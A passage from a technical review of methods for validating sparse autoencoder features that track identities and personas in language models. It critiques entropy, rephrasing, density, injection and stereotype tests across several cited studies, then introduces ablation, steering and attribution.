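$H$ is 1 if the feature is equally dense everywhere and 0 if it fires in only one category. The main text of the study doesn't mention the division by $\ln 6$, but the appendix on Llama calls the entropy normalised. The results are consistent with this, because feature 143 would have failed without the division. It is almost equally dense in five categories, so its entropy would have been about 1.6.

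| Density in the six categories | $H$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Half as dense in one as in the others | 0.99 | dropped |
| Twice as dense in one as in the others | 0.98 | dropped |
| Three times as dense in one as in the others | 0.93 | kept |
| Equal in five, absent from one | 0.90 | kept |

A cutoff of 0.95 is stricter than it sounds, because it keeps a feature that favours one category only if the feature is at least about 2.6 times as dense there as in each of the others. It would remove a feature that fires on 80% of the Assistant's replies and 40% of everything else, which most people would call a substantial difference.

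Feature 2575 at layer 9, which makes characters describe themselves as an AI or a language model, is one of the study's most important features, but it only just passed the filter. Its densities are 94.9% for the Assistant, 98.9% for the robot, 47.0% to 77.3% for the other personas and 21.1% for stories, and its entropy is 0.949. If it had fired in 21.6% of stories, the filter would have removed it, and the case that personas keep the Assistant's identity would be much weaker.

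The density ratio a feature needs to pass the cutoff also depends on the number of identities. With two identities, a feature passes if it is 1.7 times as dense for one as for the other, but with the 15 identities of Lutz and colleagues, a feature that favours one of them needs a ratio of about 4.2. It would be simpler to set a minimum ratio or difference in density and use it for any number of identities.

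This filter doesn't measure how strongly a feature fires. If a feature fires in every sample, but five times as strongly for one identity as for the others, its entropy is 1 and the filter removes it. The same feature would rank highly on a contrast score based on mean activation, so it makes sense to check both scores before removing any feature.

### A gentle rephrasing test

Only the third filter directly targets template artifacts, and it is a fairly weak test for personas. "You're" barely rewords "You are", and "Respond as" still names the persona in an opening instruction. For example, a feature for the word "dog" would pass every version of the test for Poppy.

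The test for story features was harder than the one for persona features because the model had to continue an opening without being asked for a story. About 60% of the story-only features in each layer failed. Danilov and colleagues kept these in a separate "onset-only" group, which includes feature 4360, the one that depends on the user's request. An equivalent test for personas would remove the "You are" line and begin with a reply already in character. If persona features failed at a similar rate, the list of features that passed would be quite different.

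The default Assistant has no opening persona line to rephrase, so a feature that responds to the absence of that line could be mistaken for an Assistant feature. Feature 1697 fits that pattern, since it fires in 82.5% of the Assistant's samples and at most 16.8% of any persona's samples. However, amplifying it makes personas behave like overeager assistants, which counts against a purely superficial explanation. Giving the Assistant an irrelevant opening line, such as "You are reading message 12", would test more directly whether the feature responds to the missing line.

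The study did not apply the rephrasing test to pronouns, because they occur at different positions in different samples. This is a weak reason, since the study handles variable positions elsewhere by taking the highest activation on any occurrence, which would also work on rephrased prompts. The exemption covers the 7, 19 and 8 surviving features that peak on "you", plus an unstated number that peak on "I". The "you" in a user's message comes after the persona line, so activations on it can depend on that line, as activations at the boundary can.

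The filter also doesn't check whether a feature stays inactive when the frame appears without the identity. "You are late again" in an ordinary chat would test this, because it uses the frame's wording but assigns no role.

### What the survivors showed

Danilov and colleagues sorted the remaining features mainly by how steering them changed the text. Narrative features make the writing more vivid, Tone features change its register, and Concept features introduce a subject such as teaching or machinery. They also counted a feature as present in a setting if its share of mean activation there was at least half its highest share in any setting.

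| | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative features | 27 | 35 | 30 |
| Tone features | 5 | 48 | 36 |
| Concept features | 2 | 24 | 42 |
| Assistant-inducing features | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Present in Assistant and Roleplay | 30 | 44 | 24 |
| Present in Roleplay and Story | 7 | 14 | 7 |
| Present in Assistant and Story | 1 | 7 | 4 |

The personas share many features with the Assistant and become more distinct in deeper layers. The Assistant and all four personas share 24 features at layer 9 but only nine at layer 22. Jane is closest to the Assistant in tone and subject matter, while the robot has the strongest Assistant-inducing features. Stories have almost none of the features for the Assistant's traits or identity, apart from feature 2575. This pattern is the basis for the study's claim that personas, unlike story characters, keep a core of Assistant features.

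The evenness filter exaggerates how separate the categories are. It removes features that are about equally dense for the Assistant, the personas and stories, which would usually have counted in all three overlaps. The study's description of Assistant and Story as "close to being disjoint" therefore applies only to features that differ between categories. The filter doesn't explain why the Assistant shares more features with the personas than stories do, because it removes the same features from both counts.

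The Assistant and the personas answer largely the same messages, from a user who is upset or excited about something, but the story samples don't involve replying to such a user. Feature 143, which represents comforting the user, fires in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and every persona and never in stories. It could represent a trait that personas inherit from the Assistant, or sympathetic replies by anyone. Testing a story in which one character comforts another, or an emotional message that ends by asking for a story, would help distinguish these explanations.

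Feature 2575 is better evidence for the shared core. It fires in 77.3% of samples for Jane, a human teacher, even though comforting someone doesn't require a model to represent itself as an AI. The narrower feature for being Gemma fires in only 22.2% of Jane's samples. The personas seem to keep a general AI identity in the early layers and much less of the specific Gemma identity in later ones.

The researchers repeated the study on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with SAEs that a different group had trained. The same frequency and entropy thresholds left 274, 314 and 417 features in three layers. The Assistant shared 45, 27 and 34 features with the personas but only 0, 2 and 4 with stories. Features for the Assistant's traits and identity fired in 56.4% of persona samples on average and at most 0.1% of stories. A quirk of Gemma or its SAEs is therefore unlikely to explain the result. The replication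 can't rule out a problem with the prompts, because it used the same ones.

A frequency filter can remove a feature that rarely fires but still affects the model's behavior. Features 133 and 4360, which are active in roleplay and stories, belong to what the study calls Immersive Simulation Mode, in which the model writes as a character instead of describing one. Feature 133 fires in only 4.3% of the Assistant's samples, but this rises to 23% when the user expresses stress. In some of the samples where it fires, the Assistant adopts a theatrical style, with stage directions such as "(Chuckles softly)". Suppressing the feature restores the Assistant's usual manner. The 40% floor would have removed this feature as sporadic if the dataset had contained only Assistant conversations, but the filter kept it because it is common elsewhere in the dataset.

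Llama has a similar feature that fires in none of the single-turn Assistant samples, but in a pilot with 12 emotional conversations, it rose to the usual persona level by the fourth turn. Low density can therefore mean that the prompts were too short.

### Scoring the risk of an artifact

A researcher can measure how much of a feature's activity the format explains, instead of running a yes-or-no test on rewordings. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, did this for features that predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They gave two Gemma 3 models questions from eight datasets, using three templates and several answer orders.

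Each feature gets four scores. The template score is the share of variation in activation that the template explains, after subtracting the average across templates for each question and answer order. The letter score is a similar measure for the label of the correct answer. The third score measures how much the activation changes when the answers swap places, and the fourth measures its strongest association with the topic, length or wording of the text. The researchers convert each score to a percentile among the features tested in the same setting and use the highest of the four as the feature's artifact risk. They exclude a feature if its risk exceeds 0.80 in any setting that contributes to its selection.

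They also applied the score to features chosen by an adapted version of HalluSAE, a method for detecting hallucinations. Of its 711 features, 679 (95.5%) scored above 0.80 in every setting where the method had selected them.

Because the score is a percentile, it has to be compared with a base rate. By construction, a fifth of all features exceed 0.80 on each component. If the four components were independent, 59% of features would exceed 0.80 on at least one, even in a dataset with no serious artifacts. The highest possible share is 80%, which occurs when no feature is in the top fifth on more than one component. In HalluSAE, 98.9% of selections exceeded the threshold, counting a feature each time it was selected, so its features are unusually dependent on format, letters or topic by these measures.

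Some of the difference could still come from density. Suppose a feature fires at strength $a$ only in the first of three templates, on a share $p$ of $N$ combinations of question and answer order. In each combination where it fires, subtracting the average leaves $2a/3$, $-a/3$ and $-a/3$. The template score is then:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\tfrac{2}{3}\,p^2 N a^2}{\tfrac{2}{3}\,p N a^2} = p$$

The template score is the variation between template averages divided by the total variation. A feature that fires only on one template scores 1 if it fires on every question in that template, but only 0.01 if it fires on 1% of them. HalluSAE's features fire on a median of 58% of prompts, compared with about 0.13% for the features the audit chose itself. The audit's own features could therefore depend heavily on one template without getting a high score.

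For identities, this would let through the artifacts that affect small groups. A feature that fires on "As a Sikh" in one template, and on none of 14 other identities, can score at most 1/15. This can be fixed by calculating the score only over combinations of identity and closing request on which the feature fires in at least one template. The feature then scores 1, however rare Sikhs are in the dataset.

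The fourth component also needs to change. A real feature for Muslims should correlate with words about Islam, and Nourbakhsh and colleagues would count this correlation as dependence on the text. An identity study could still control for length and unrelated topics, but not for the words that express the identity.

Even with the filter, 26 of the 55 features the audit selected for its main experiments carried an artifact or semantic label. A feature that passes the 0.80 threshold is less suspect than most, but it could still have either label.

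### Requiring every template to agree

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, used a simpler rule with a stricter frequency requirement. They looked for features of operations such as copying a word or applying a rule given in the prompt. Each of four tasks had 1,000 prompt families, with 50 queries per family. Prompts in a family share a fixed element, such as a template or a set of worked examples. They kept a feature only if it fired on at least 90% of all examples and, in at least 90% of families, on at least 90% of the queries.

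This left between 4 and 78 features per task, out of about 65,000. Removing all of a task's selected features at once always reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of other features with similar frequency and strength. In one SAE, for example, removing nine selected features cut accuracy on a labelling task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing matched controls left it at 93.6% on average.

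Checking each family separately screens out features that an overall average would let through. A feature that fires on every prompt in half the templates and on none in the rest has a density of 50%, which passes a 40% floor but fails this rule. For identities, each template can serve as a family. With 12 templates, a feature would have to fire reliably in 11.

The rule has no comparison prompts, though, so it passes features that fire on everything and features for a format that all the families share. For example, one of the tasks puts "A:" before every answer, and a feature for that marker would satisfy the rule. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their features may reflect input structure or formatting. An identity study needs to run the same prompts with a control word in the slot and should drop features that meet the rule on both sets. A 90% floor is also strict for identity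 features, which often miss some ways of expressing a concept. A lower floor applied to every template would keep the useful part of the rule.

### Looking for the artifacts first

All these methods start with candidates and try to remove the bad ones. It can be easier to search for format features first and then check whether any are on the list. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) wanted to find format features for a different reason. Reward models, which score answers during the training of chat models, tend to prefer answers with bold text and bullet points even when the content is wrong.

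They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown, a simple formatting language, and then copy each one with only the markup removed. For every feature, they averaged the activation over each answer and subtracted the plain version's average from the Markdown version's. They ranked features higher when this difference was large and varied little between pairs, and kept the top ten. In six reward models based on Llama, setting these features to zero raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 percentage points on comparisons where the wrong answer was better formatted. Accuracy fell by 5.1 points where the right answer was better formatted, as expected if the models had been relying on formatting.

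Feature 10175 at layer 3 fires on the double asterisks that mark bold text, but its automatic label describes "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts". Someone choosing features by label could easily mistake it for a feature that responds to meaning.

To screen identity features, the researcher would keep the identity fixed and change the frame, comparing "As a Muslim, I think rents are too high" with "I'm Muslim, and I think rents are too high". Repeating this for all the identities gives a list of features that respond to "As a". Any candidate on that list may be a template artifact. Frames are harder to isolate than Markdown because removing one usually changes the grammar, so it is better to test several pairs of frames than one.

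Sun and colleagues left special tokens out of their averages, so repeating their procedure would miss features that respond to turn markers. They found most of the format features in layers 1 to 3, but searched only the first ten layers because the SAEs worked poorly on these reward models after that. Their result therefore doesn't justify assuming that a candidate from layer 17 is free of format effects.

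The study's score divides the average difference by its variability, after rescaling both to run from 0 to 1. A feature that almost never fires has almost no variability, so it can score highly even when the difference is negligible. The top features in the study do look like Markdown features, but anyone using the formula should first remove features that barely respond.

A format feature can also carry useful information. Sun and colleagues found features in one reward model and removed them from another, Tulu, whose average accuracy fell from 66.5% to 60.0%. Removing features selected on Tulu itself raised its accuracy to 68.1%. So if a candidate responds to a frame, it is better to test it further than to delete it at once, especially if it responds more strongly to the identity.

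### Very dense features

Many searches exclude features that fire almost everywhere. A feature that is always on can't distinguish one identity from another by whether it fires, and it may represent position, punctuation or some general property of text. Nourbakhsh and colleagues require a density below 95%, while the search for persona features with turn-averaged SAEs used a limit of 20%.

Dense features can have large effects without having much to do with the concept under study. Changing one of HalluSAE's dense features at the final token of the prompt shifted the model's preference between the right answer and its closest rival by 1.76 on average, compared with 0.15 for the features the audit had selected. However, changing dense features didn't correct wrong answers detectably more often than changing the selected ones.

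But some dense features clearly matter. Hoang and colleagues' features fire on at least 90% of the examples in their task, and without them the model loses much of its ability to do some of the tasks. Feature 143 fires in 88% of Danilov and colleagues' samples, and steering with it makes the model comfort the user. Removing features that fire in more than 20% of those samples would eliminate 14 of their 15 Assistant-inducing features and keep only the one that fires exclusively in stories.

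Much of the disagreement about density comes from not specifying which texts it is measured on. A feature for the default Assistant should fire in nearly every ordinary chat, because the default Assistant is nearly always the one speaking. High density would be a reason to drop the feature if it also appeared in web text, stories and messages by other people. Measuring density on texts without the identity avoids penalising features that fire often because the identity is often present. If a dense feature varies in strength between identities, its mean activation can still be informative, so it belongs in a separate group for inspection.

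### The cost to rarely expressed identities

Density limits can remove features for very common identities, and frequency floors can remove features for rare ones. In a dataset balanced across 15 identities, a perfect feature for one identity fires on 6.7% of the prompts, so a 40% floor over the whole dataset would remove the perfect feature for every identity. The rate can be even lower in natural text. Only 4.3% of the discharge summaries that Ahsan and Wallace studied mention race, so a feature that fired on every mention of any race, and nothing else, would be active in 4.3% of them.

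More data from the same source doesn't help, because the percentage stays the same. Calculating the floor separately for each identity is an improvement, as the category results of Danilov and colleagues illustrate, but it doesn't account for differences between types of cue. In the design of Lutz and colleagues, five-sixths of the prompts for each identity use a surname. A feature that fires on every explicit label and structured field, but on no names, therefore reaches only 17% for its own identity. The floor would discard this good detector of stated identity because the dataset contains more names. Calculating a separate percentage for each type of cue avoids this.

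Nourbakhsh and colleagues set their minimums as numbers of prompts, not percentages. A feature must fire on at least 20 prompts before they calculate its artifact risk, and on at least 100 in at least one setting to be eligible for selection. This is fairer to rare identities because a researcher can meet the requirement by writing more prompts. A feature that fires on 30% of the prompts about Jains needs 334 of them to reach 100. If the study has only 120, the feature will probably fire on about 36, which is enough to calculate its artifact risk but not to select it. A researcher could then reasonably conclude that the evidence is too thin, but not that the model lacks a feature for Jains.

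That distinction is easy to lose in an audit that covers many groups. The larger groups end up with several features each and the smaller ones with none, and the floor alone may explain the difference. It helps to report how many candidates each filter removed for each identity, and to repeat the screening with a lower floor. Danilov and colleagues acknowledge that different thresholds could change their exact counts. For a group with only two or three candidates, a small change could decide whether any remain.

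## Testing the feature on new wording

A feature that detects the word "Muslim" rather than the identity can pass every filter so far, because it can vary with the identity and keep firing after a mild rewording. To identify such a feature, a researcher needs texts in which the identity, the word and the frame don't always appear together. Ma and colleagues tested reasoning features this way, first by inserting tokens into unrelated text and then with counterexamples written by a language model.

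### Inserting a feature's favourite tokens

Ma and colleagues compared texts that contain step-by-step reasoning with ordinary web text. They cut every text to 64 tokens, took each feature's highest activation in each text, and kept the 100 features with the largest Cohen's $d$ (78 in one case). They did this in 22 set-ups covering six models, several layers and two collections of reasoning text, though two of the set-ups used a different ranking score.

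In one test of candidate reasoning features, researchers found the tokens on which each feature fired most strongly in reasoning texts and inserted a few of them into web text. A feature that represents reasoning shouldn't fire just because a word like "wait" has been added to a recipe. One version of the test put three tokens at the start of the text, another scattered them through it, and a third replaced random words with them. Other versions inserted short phrases, or added the words that usually come before the tokens.

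They measured the change in activation with Cohen's $d$ and classed each feature by the version that had the largest effect. A $d$ of at least 0.8 counts as large, 0.5 as medium and 0.2 as small, provided the change is also statistically significant. These are the averages for each model, leaving out the two set-ups with other ranking scores:

| Model | Set-ups | Large | Medium | Small | Negligible |
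|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 6 | 53.2% | 12.3% | 17.5% | 17.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 6 | 37.3% | 11.2% | 18.5% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2 | 35.5% | 13.0% | 19.5% | 32.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 31.5% | 17.5% | 26.0% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 6.7% | 6.2% | 31.5% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 | 1.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% | 50.5% |

In the 14 set-ups with Gemma 3 and DeepSeek, between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded to the inserted tokens. Across all 22 set-ups, the range was 43–96%. The models differed greatly in how strongly the candidates responded, and most responses in Gemma 2 were small. Small effects are the least convincing, because taking the best of several versions gives each feature several chances to pass. Excluding the small effects lowers the range for the 14 set-ups to 29–75%.

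As in ranking, a large $d$ can reflect a tiny change in activation, so an identity study should also report the injected activation as a share of the activation on the original prompts.

Inserting random tokens would be a useful control, because any insertion disrupts the text. The control matters most for tokens inserted at the start, which had the largest effect for about 70% of features in a representative set-up.

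The tokens a feature fires on poorly predict whether it will respond to injection. Ma and colleagues calculated how much of each candidate's total activation came from its 30 strongest tokens. In Gemma-3-4B at layer 17, 32% of the candidates selected on maths problems got more than half of their activation from those tokens, yet 90% of the candidates responded to injection. In Gemma-3-12B at layer 22, 73% of the candidates selected on general questions got more than half of their activation from those tokens, but 56% of the candidates responded.

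### Writing counterexamples

In each set-up, up to 20 features that didn't respond to injection went through a second test. Google's Gemini 3 Pro read each feature's top tokens and texts and proposed what the feature might detect. It then wrote text that fitted the pattern but contained no reasoning. It also paraphrased the feature's top reasoning texts.

A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it pushed the feature above half of its highest activation on the original texts. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each.

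None of the 248 features tested in the 14 main set-ups passed, and Gemini classed 236 of them as confounds with high confidence. All 117 features tested in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 also failed. Many features responded to openings such as "Let's break down", and others to formal phrases such as "The problem asks". Resistance to injected tokens did not make the Gemma 2 features any better at tracking reasoning, which is a warning for identity work.

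All of these candidates would be hard to defend as clean reasoning features, although Ma and colleagues do not rule out mixed or distributed ones.

The test is also very demanding, because a capable model given ten rounds can probably find exceptions for almost any feature. Even the unusually clean Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues studied misses some Arabic prefixes. Running the test on a few similarly clean features would show roughly how often it rejects good ones. For identity features, it seems more informative to write a fixed set of texts in advance and report how often the feature fires on each kind than to ask whether anyone can find an exception.

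### An identity word is real evidence

The injection test needs to change for identity concepts. The word "wait" can easily occur in a text with no reasoning, but the word "Muslim" is evidence that a text concerns Muslims. A good feature for Muslims should often respond to that word, so a response to it doesn't show that the feature is an artifact.

Before inserting the tokens that activate a feature most strongly into unrelated text, a researcher can sort them by what a response to each would suggest. Suppose a candidate feature for "Muslim" fires most strongly on "As", "think", "mosque" and "Muslim", and the unrelated text is a weather report. "As a" and "I think" carry no information about religion, so a strong response to those alone suggests that the feature detects the template. A response to "mosque" suggests that the feature covers Islam as a topic. Both an identity feature and a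 word detector would respond to "Muslim", so that response can't distinguish between them.

Injection also produces broken text, in which a loose "Muslim" describes nobody in particular. Complete sentences are better for telling these possibilities apart.

### A test table for one candidate

The table uses a hypothetical candidate feature for "Christian", which a researcher selected with prompts such as "As a Christian, I think rents are too high". Each of the last five columns is for one thing the feature may track: a Christian speaker, any Christian person in the text, the word "Christian", Christianity as a topic, or the template phrase "As a".

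| Test | Example | Speaker | Any person | Word | Topic | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out template | "I'm a Christian and I cycle to work." | fires | fires | fires | fires | silent |
| Same frame, another identity | "As a Buddhist, I think rents are too high." | silent | silent | silent | silent | fires |
| Described, never named | "I'm active in a Bible study group." | fires | fires | silent | fires | silent |
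| Word in another sense | "She works for the fashion house Christian Dior." | silent | silent | fires | silent | silent |
| Identity denied | "I'm not a Christian." | silent | silent | fires | fires | silent |
| Identity of someone else | "I'm an atheist, but my neighbour is a Christian." | silent | fires | fires | fires | silent |
| Topic without a person | "The Bible was one of the first printed books." | silent | silent | silent | fires | silent |

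Each of the five readings predicts a different pattern across the rows, but no single row separates them all. The first row identifies only the frame detector. The description identifies the word detector, and only the denial or the printed Bible can distinguish a feature for Christian people from one for Christianity. The denial is probably the least reliable row, because someone who says "I'm not a Christian" has still mentioned Christians. A feature that fails only on that row may be good enough for many purposes.

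"Fires" and "silent" need definitions before the test begins. Ma and colleagues use reasonable starting thresholds, counting a feature as firing above half of its original activation and silent below 5% of it. The median activation on the selection prompts would be a steadier reference than the maximum, which depends on a single text. Each row also needs many examples, because a candidate might fire on only some of them. For instance, it might fire on 95% of the held-out templates, 40% of the descriptions and 60% of the texts about Dior. This would suggest that the feature responds mostly to the word but also somewhat to the meaning.

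#### Words that change meaning later

The word-sense test can wrongly fail a good feature because the model processes text from left to right. In "Christian Dior makes coats", nothing before "Christian" indicates a fashion brand, so even a perfect identity feature might fire there. The same applies to "White" at the start of "White House officials". A better test puts the context first, as in "The president flew back to the White House", and also measures the activation on "House" and later words. "I'm not a Christian" avoids the problem because the denial comes before the word.

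A feature can also fire on part of an unrelated word. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes a feature of Llama-3.1-8B (layer 29, feature 30028) that is automatically labelled "references to coffee" but also fires on the "coff" in "coffin". At that token, the model has not yet read the rest of the word. However, when the researchers suppressed the feature and asked the model to continue a sentence about a funeral, it avoided "coffin" and used words like "casket". The feature therefore seems to represent the letters "coff" at least as much as the drink.

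Ronge and colleagues also found that a feature labelled as the word "Morocco" responds to the token "mor" and to other words that contain those letters. A researcher looking for a feature for Moroccans could easily choose it. Checking how the model splits each identity word into tokens, and testing unrelated words that share a token with it, can help catch this mistake.

Their example of a good feature is number 9463 at layer 18, which fires on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese, though it misses some, including "ristretto" and "crema". Translation is a strong wording test because it changes almost every word, but a feature could pass by responding to the word for "Christian" in several languages. Such a feature would still need to pass the description test. Ronge and colleagues present their cases as examples and didn't measure how common either kind of feature is.

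#### Describing an identity without naming it

*Beneath the Surface* (Pan, Raj and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for biases that appear when a text only hints at who someone is, and its descriptions suit the third row of the table. The Muslim character fasts from dawn to sunset during a special time of the year, and one of the Christian characters wears a silver cross necklace. An older person is described as a grandmother in a nursing home, and a poor person as living from paycheck to paycheck.

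The list needs editing for this purpose. Some entries name the identity ("Kai, a Muslim"), so they belong with the held-out templates. Others are too vague. Many people who aren't Muslim wear loose clothes with long sleeves, and a vegetarian who respects all living things could be a Jain or a Hindu instead of a Buddhist. One of the "young" characters belongs to Generation X, whose members are now in their forties or older.

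A model may also fail to take the hint. In one part of the benchmark, Pan and colleagues changed a character's religion and measured how far this shifted a model's preference between two continuations. With Llama-3.1-8B, they counted the pairs of texts, out of about 9,300 for each type of description, in which the shift was at least 20 points out of 100:

| How the text conveys religion | Pairs with a shift of at least 20 points |
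|---|---|
| Names it | 4,057 |
| Describes a practice | 1,535 |
| Describes clothing or a religious item | 68 |

These numbers measure bias, not whether the model recognised the religion, but they suggest that clothing is a weak cue for this model. If the feature doesn't activate on a description, the researcher should ask the model which religion Kai probably has before counting the result as a failure. If the model can't identify the religion, the lack of activation is uninformative about the feature.

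### Stereotype features are not identity features

A feature can also depend on a common belief about a group. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) looked for features linked to stereotypes in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They used parallel questions in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish about six social categories, including age, gender and disability.

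In one question, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab on a phone, and the model has to choose who was uncomfortable using it. The text doesn't contain the answer, but the stereotype favours the grandfather. The researchers used the same story, which mentions both people, and changed only the answer at the end. They selected the features whose activations differed most between "grandfather" and "grandson". This should exclude a feature for age in general, which fires on both.

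This control keeps the people in the story the same, but the word on which the researchers read the activations still varies. A feature for old men fires on "grandfather" and not on "grandson", whatever the question. If the stereotyped answer is usually the older person, that feature will look like a stereotype feature. An equal number of questions that ask who *was* comfortable with the phone would cancel the effect, because the stereotyped answer to those questions is "grandson".

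The labels of the selected features are consistent with this concern. In Llama-Scope, one of the four suites of SAEs in the study, 139 of the 1,741 selected features had labels on Neuronpedia. Tumurchuluun and colleagues judged that 123 of these labels matched the social category they had selected the feature for. The labels fell into groups such as gendered pronouns, family roles, body weight and LGBTQ+ terms. These seem closer to each category's vocabulary than to stereotypes about it, although automatic labels are only a rough guide.

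#### How closely the features match particular words

The study also tested whether each feature's direction points towards a particular word in the model's output. For each feature, the researchers found the output token with the most similar direction, which they call the feature's lexical anchor. They set a threshold for this similarity at the 99th percentile of the results for random directions.

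| SAE suite | Features above the threshold | Average number of active features, out of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Scope | 46.9% | 50 of 32,768 |
| Gemma-Scope | 41.7% | 158 of 16,384 |
| Llama-Multi | 8.8% | 10,827 of 32,768 |
| Qwen-Multi | 0.8% | 26,893 of 32,768 |

About a third of the features in Llama-Multi and four-fifths of those in Qwen-Multi are active at once, so these SAEs are hardly sparse. The position of these two multilingual suites at the bottom therefore doesn't establish that their features depend less on specific words. The suites also differ in training data and other settings, and Tumurchuluun and colleagues caution against attributing the difference to any one of these factors.

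The threshold is also low, at a cosine similarity of about 0.08, so a feature can pass even if it aligns only weakly with a word. In Llama-Scope, the share of features that pass rises from 4.8% at layer 11 to 74.7% at layer 31, as expected, since late layers are close to the output. An anchor reflects a feature's output rather than what activates it, so it can't replace tests on different texts.

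#### Separating the person from the trait

A feature for old people should fire on a grandfather whether he struggles with phones or repairs them. The contrast in this study isn't designed to find such a feature, and with balanced questions it would cancel the feature out. A better design for identity uses four texts, pairing each person with each trait. An identity feature fires on the two texts about the grandfather, and a trait feature fires on the two about someone who struggles. A stereotype feature responds to the combination, so it fires more on the struggling grandfather than the separate effects of person and trait would add up to.

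Removing the selected features one at a time sometimes increased the measured bias and sometimes decreased it. For disability, removing a feature increased bias by an average of 0.280 in Llama-Scope but decreased it by an average of 0.090 in Gemma-Scope. So a feature that fires more on stereotyped answers doesn't necessarily promote the stereotype. Between 6% and 18% of the features had similar effects across languages, but none did across social categories. This could be because most of them represent the vocabulary of a single category, although noise could also make a feature's effects look inconsistent.

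### How reliable the features are

A feature with a clear meaning may still fail to activate on texts that seem to fit it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* without relying on feature labels. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activated a feature and asked for ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

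In a sample of 10,000 features from a Gemma 2 2B SAE with about a million features, 2,061 were suitable for the test. Of these, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for interpretability. Of the interpretable features, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less.

With only ten texts per feature, some of the 82 could have scored low by chance. If every feature truly fired on 80% of similar texts, about 44 of the 1,347 would still score 0.5 or less, but chance can't plausibly explain the 23 lowest scores.

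The quality of the new texts doesn't seem to explain why some failed to activate a feature. In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of the texts that failed as indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that activated it.

Poor sensitivity affects a small minority of the interpretable features that Tian and colleagues could test. The true share may be higher, because they excluded rare features and features that often stopped firing when the text was shortened. For SAEs of this size, these exclusions removed 79% of the sample. Average sensitivity also declined as SAEs got wider, so a very wide SAE isn't necessarily the best choice for an identity study.

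The candidate feature may miss a text because a more specific feature fires instead. Tian and colleagues cite earlier work in which a feature for mathematics can fail to fire on algebra because algebra has its own feature. A feature for Christians might similarly miss a text about a Catholic. The researcher should check which other features fire on the missed texts before deciding that the candidate is a word detector.

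Sensitivity is an easier test than the one using the descriptions in the table, because GPT-4.1-mini imitates the original examples. If all of those examples contain "Christian", the new texts probably will too, and a feature that only detects the word will score well.

#### When the concept takes a different form

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested a harder kind of transfer. They selected features of Gemma 2 that indicate whether the model can answer a question, using 2,000 examples in which a passage either contains the answer or doesn't. They then tried the features on other kinds of question, including equations with known or unknown variables and questions about the age of a person who was either a celebrity or unknown.

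The best features were right about 80% of the time on the original kind of question, while a classifier trained on the raw activations reached 90%. Performance on other kinds of questions was uneven. At layer 31, several features worked well on the equations and a few did well on celebrities, but they did badly on yes/no questions. The classifier also failed in places, including on celebrities. When Heindrich and colleagues selected features using the yes/no questions instead, the features often transferred considerably worse.

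Layer 20 had good features for the yes/no questions, the equations and the celebrities, but the search on the original questions had missed them. Combining several features improved accuracy on the original questions, but on the others it was no more accurate than using the best single feature.

The parallel with identity is an inference, but it is worrying because a search that uses only explicit labels could miss a feature that responds well to descriptions. If a candidate fails on descriptions, it makes sense to repeat the search with descriptions and test the new candidates on labels. If the two searches return different features and neither set transfers, the researcher has found features for two ways of expressing an identity, but no evidence of a feature for the identity itself.

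The content may still be present in the overall pattern of activations. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a small experiment, compared texts on the same topic in different forms, such as a calculation in symbols and in words. For Gemma 2 9B, the features most specific to each form overlapped little, and seven of the 19 pairs of forms shared none. Yet the full lists of feature activations were more similar for texts on the same topic than for texts on different topics, by about 0.13 in cosine similarity. That difference is modest, and the topics were as far apart as mathematics and casual conversation, so two religions would be harder to tell apart.

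## Testing the feature by intervention

A feature can activate on all the right texts and still have little influence on what the model writes. To find out what the feature does, a researcher has to change its activation while the model runs and see how the output changes.

### Ablation, steering and attribution

Let $\mathbf{x}_t$ be the activation vector at token $t$, $\mathbf{d}$ the feature's direction with length one, and $f_t$ the feature's activation, scaled to match. $F$ is a number taken from the model's output, such as the log-probability of the answer "Muslim". An intervention adds an edit $\boldsymbol{\Delta}_t$ to the activation vector:

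| Intervention | Edit at token $t$ |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $-f_t\,\mathbf{d}$ |
| Mean ablation | $(r_t - f_t)\,\mathbf{d}$ |
| Steering | $c\,\mathbf{d}$ |

Here $r_t$ is a reference value, such as the feature's average over many prompts, and $c$ is a strength the researcher chooses. The effect is the change in $F$, averaged over prompts.

Attribution estimates that effect without running the intervention:

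$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \boldsymbol{\Delta}_t \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}_t} F\Big]$$

The gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}_t} F$ measures how fast $F$ changes as the activation vector moves in each direction. Suppose a feature fires at 4 on one token, and each unit along its direction raises the log-probability of an answer by 0.05. Zero ablation removes 4 units, so the predicted change in log-probability is −0.2, which would lower a probability of 50% to about 41%. One backward pass per prompt gives the gradient for every feature, so a researcher can rank all of an SAE's features by attribution and run real interventions only on the top-ranked ones.

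Ablation tests whether the model relies on the feature when processing a given text. If the feature is inactive on that text, zero ablation changes nothing. Steering also works where the feature is inactive, but it can push the model into states that no text would produce.

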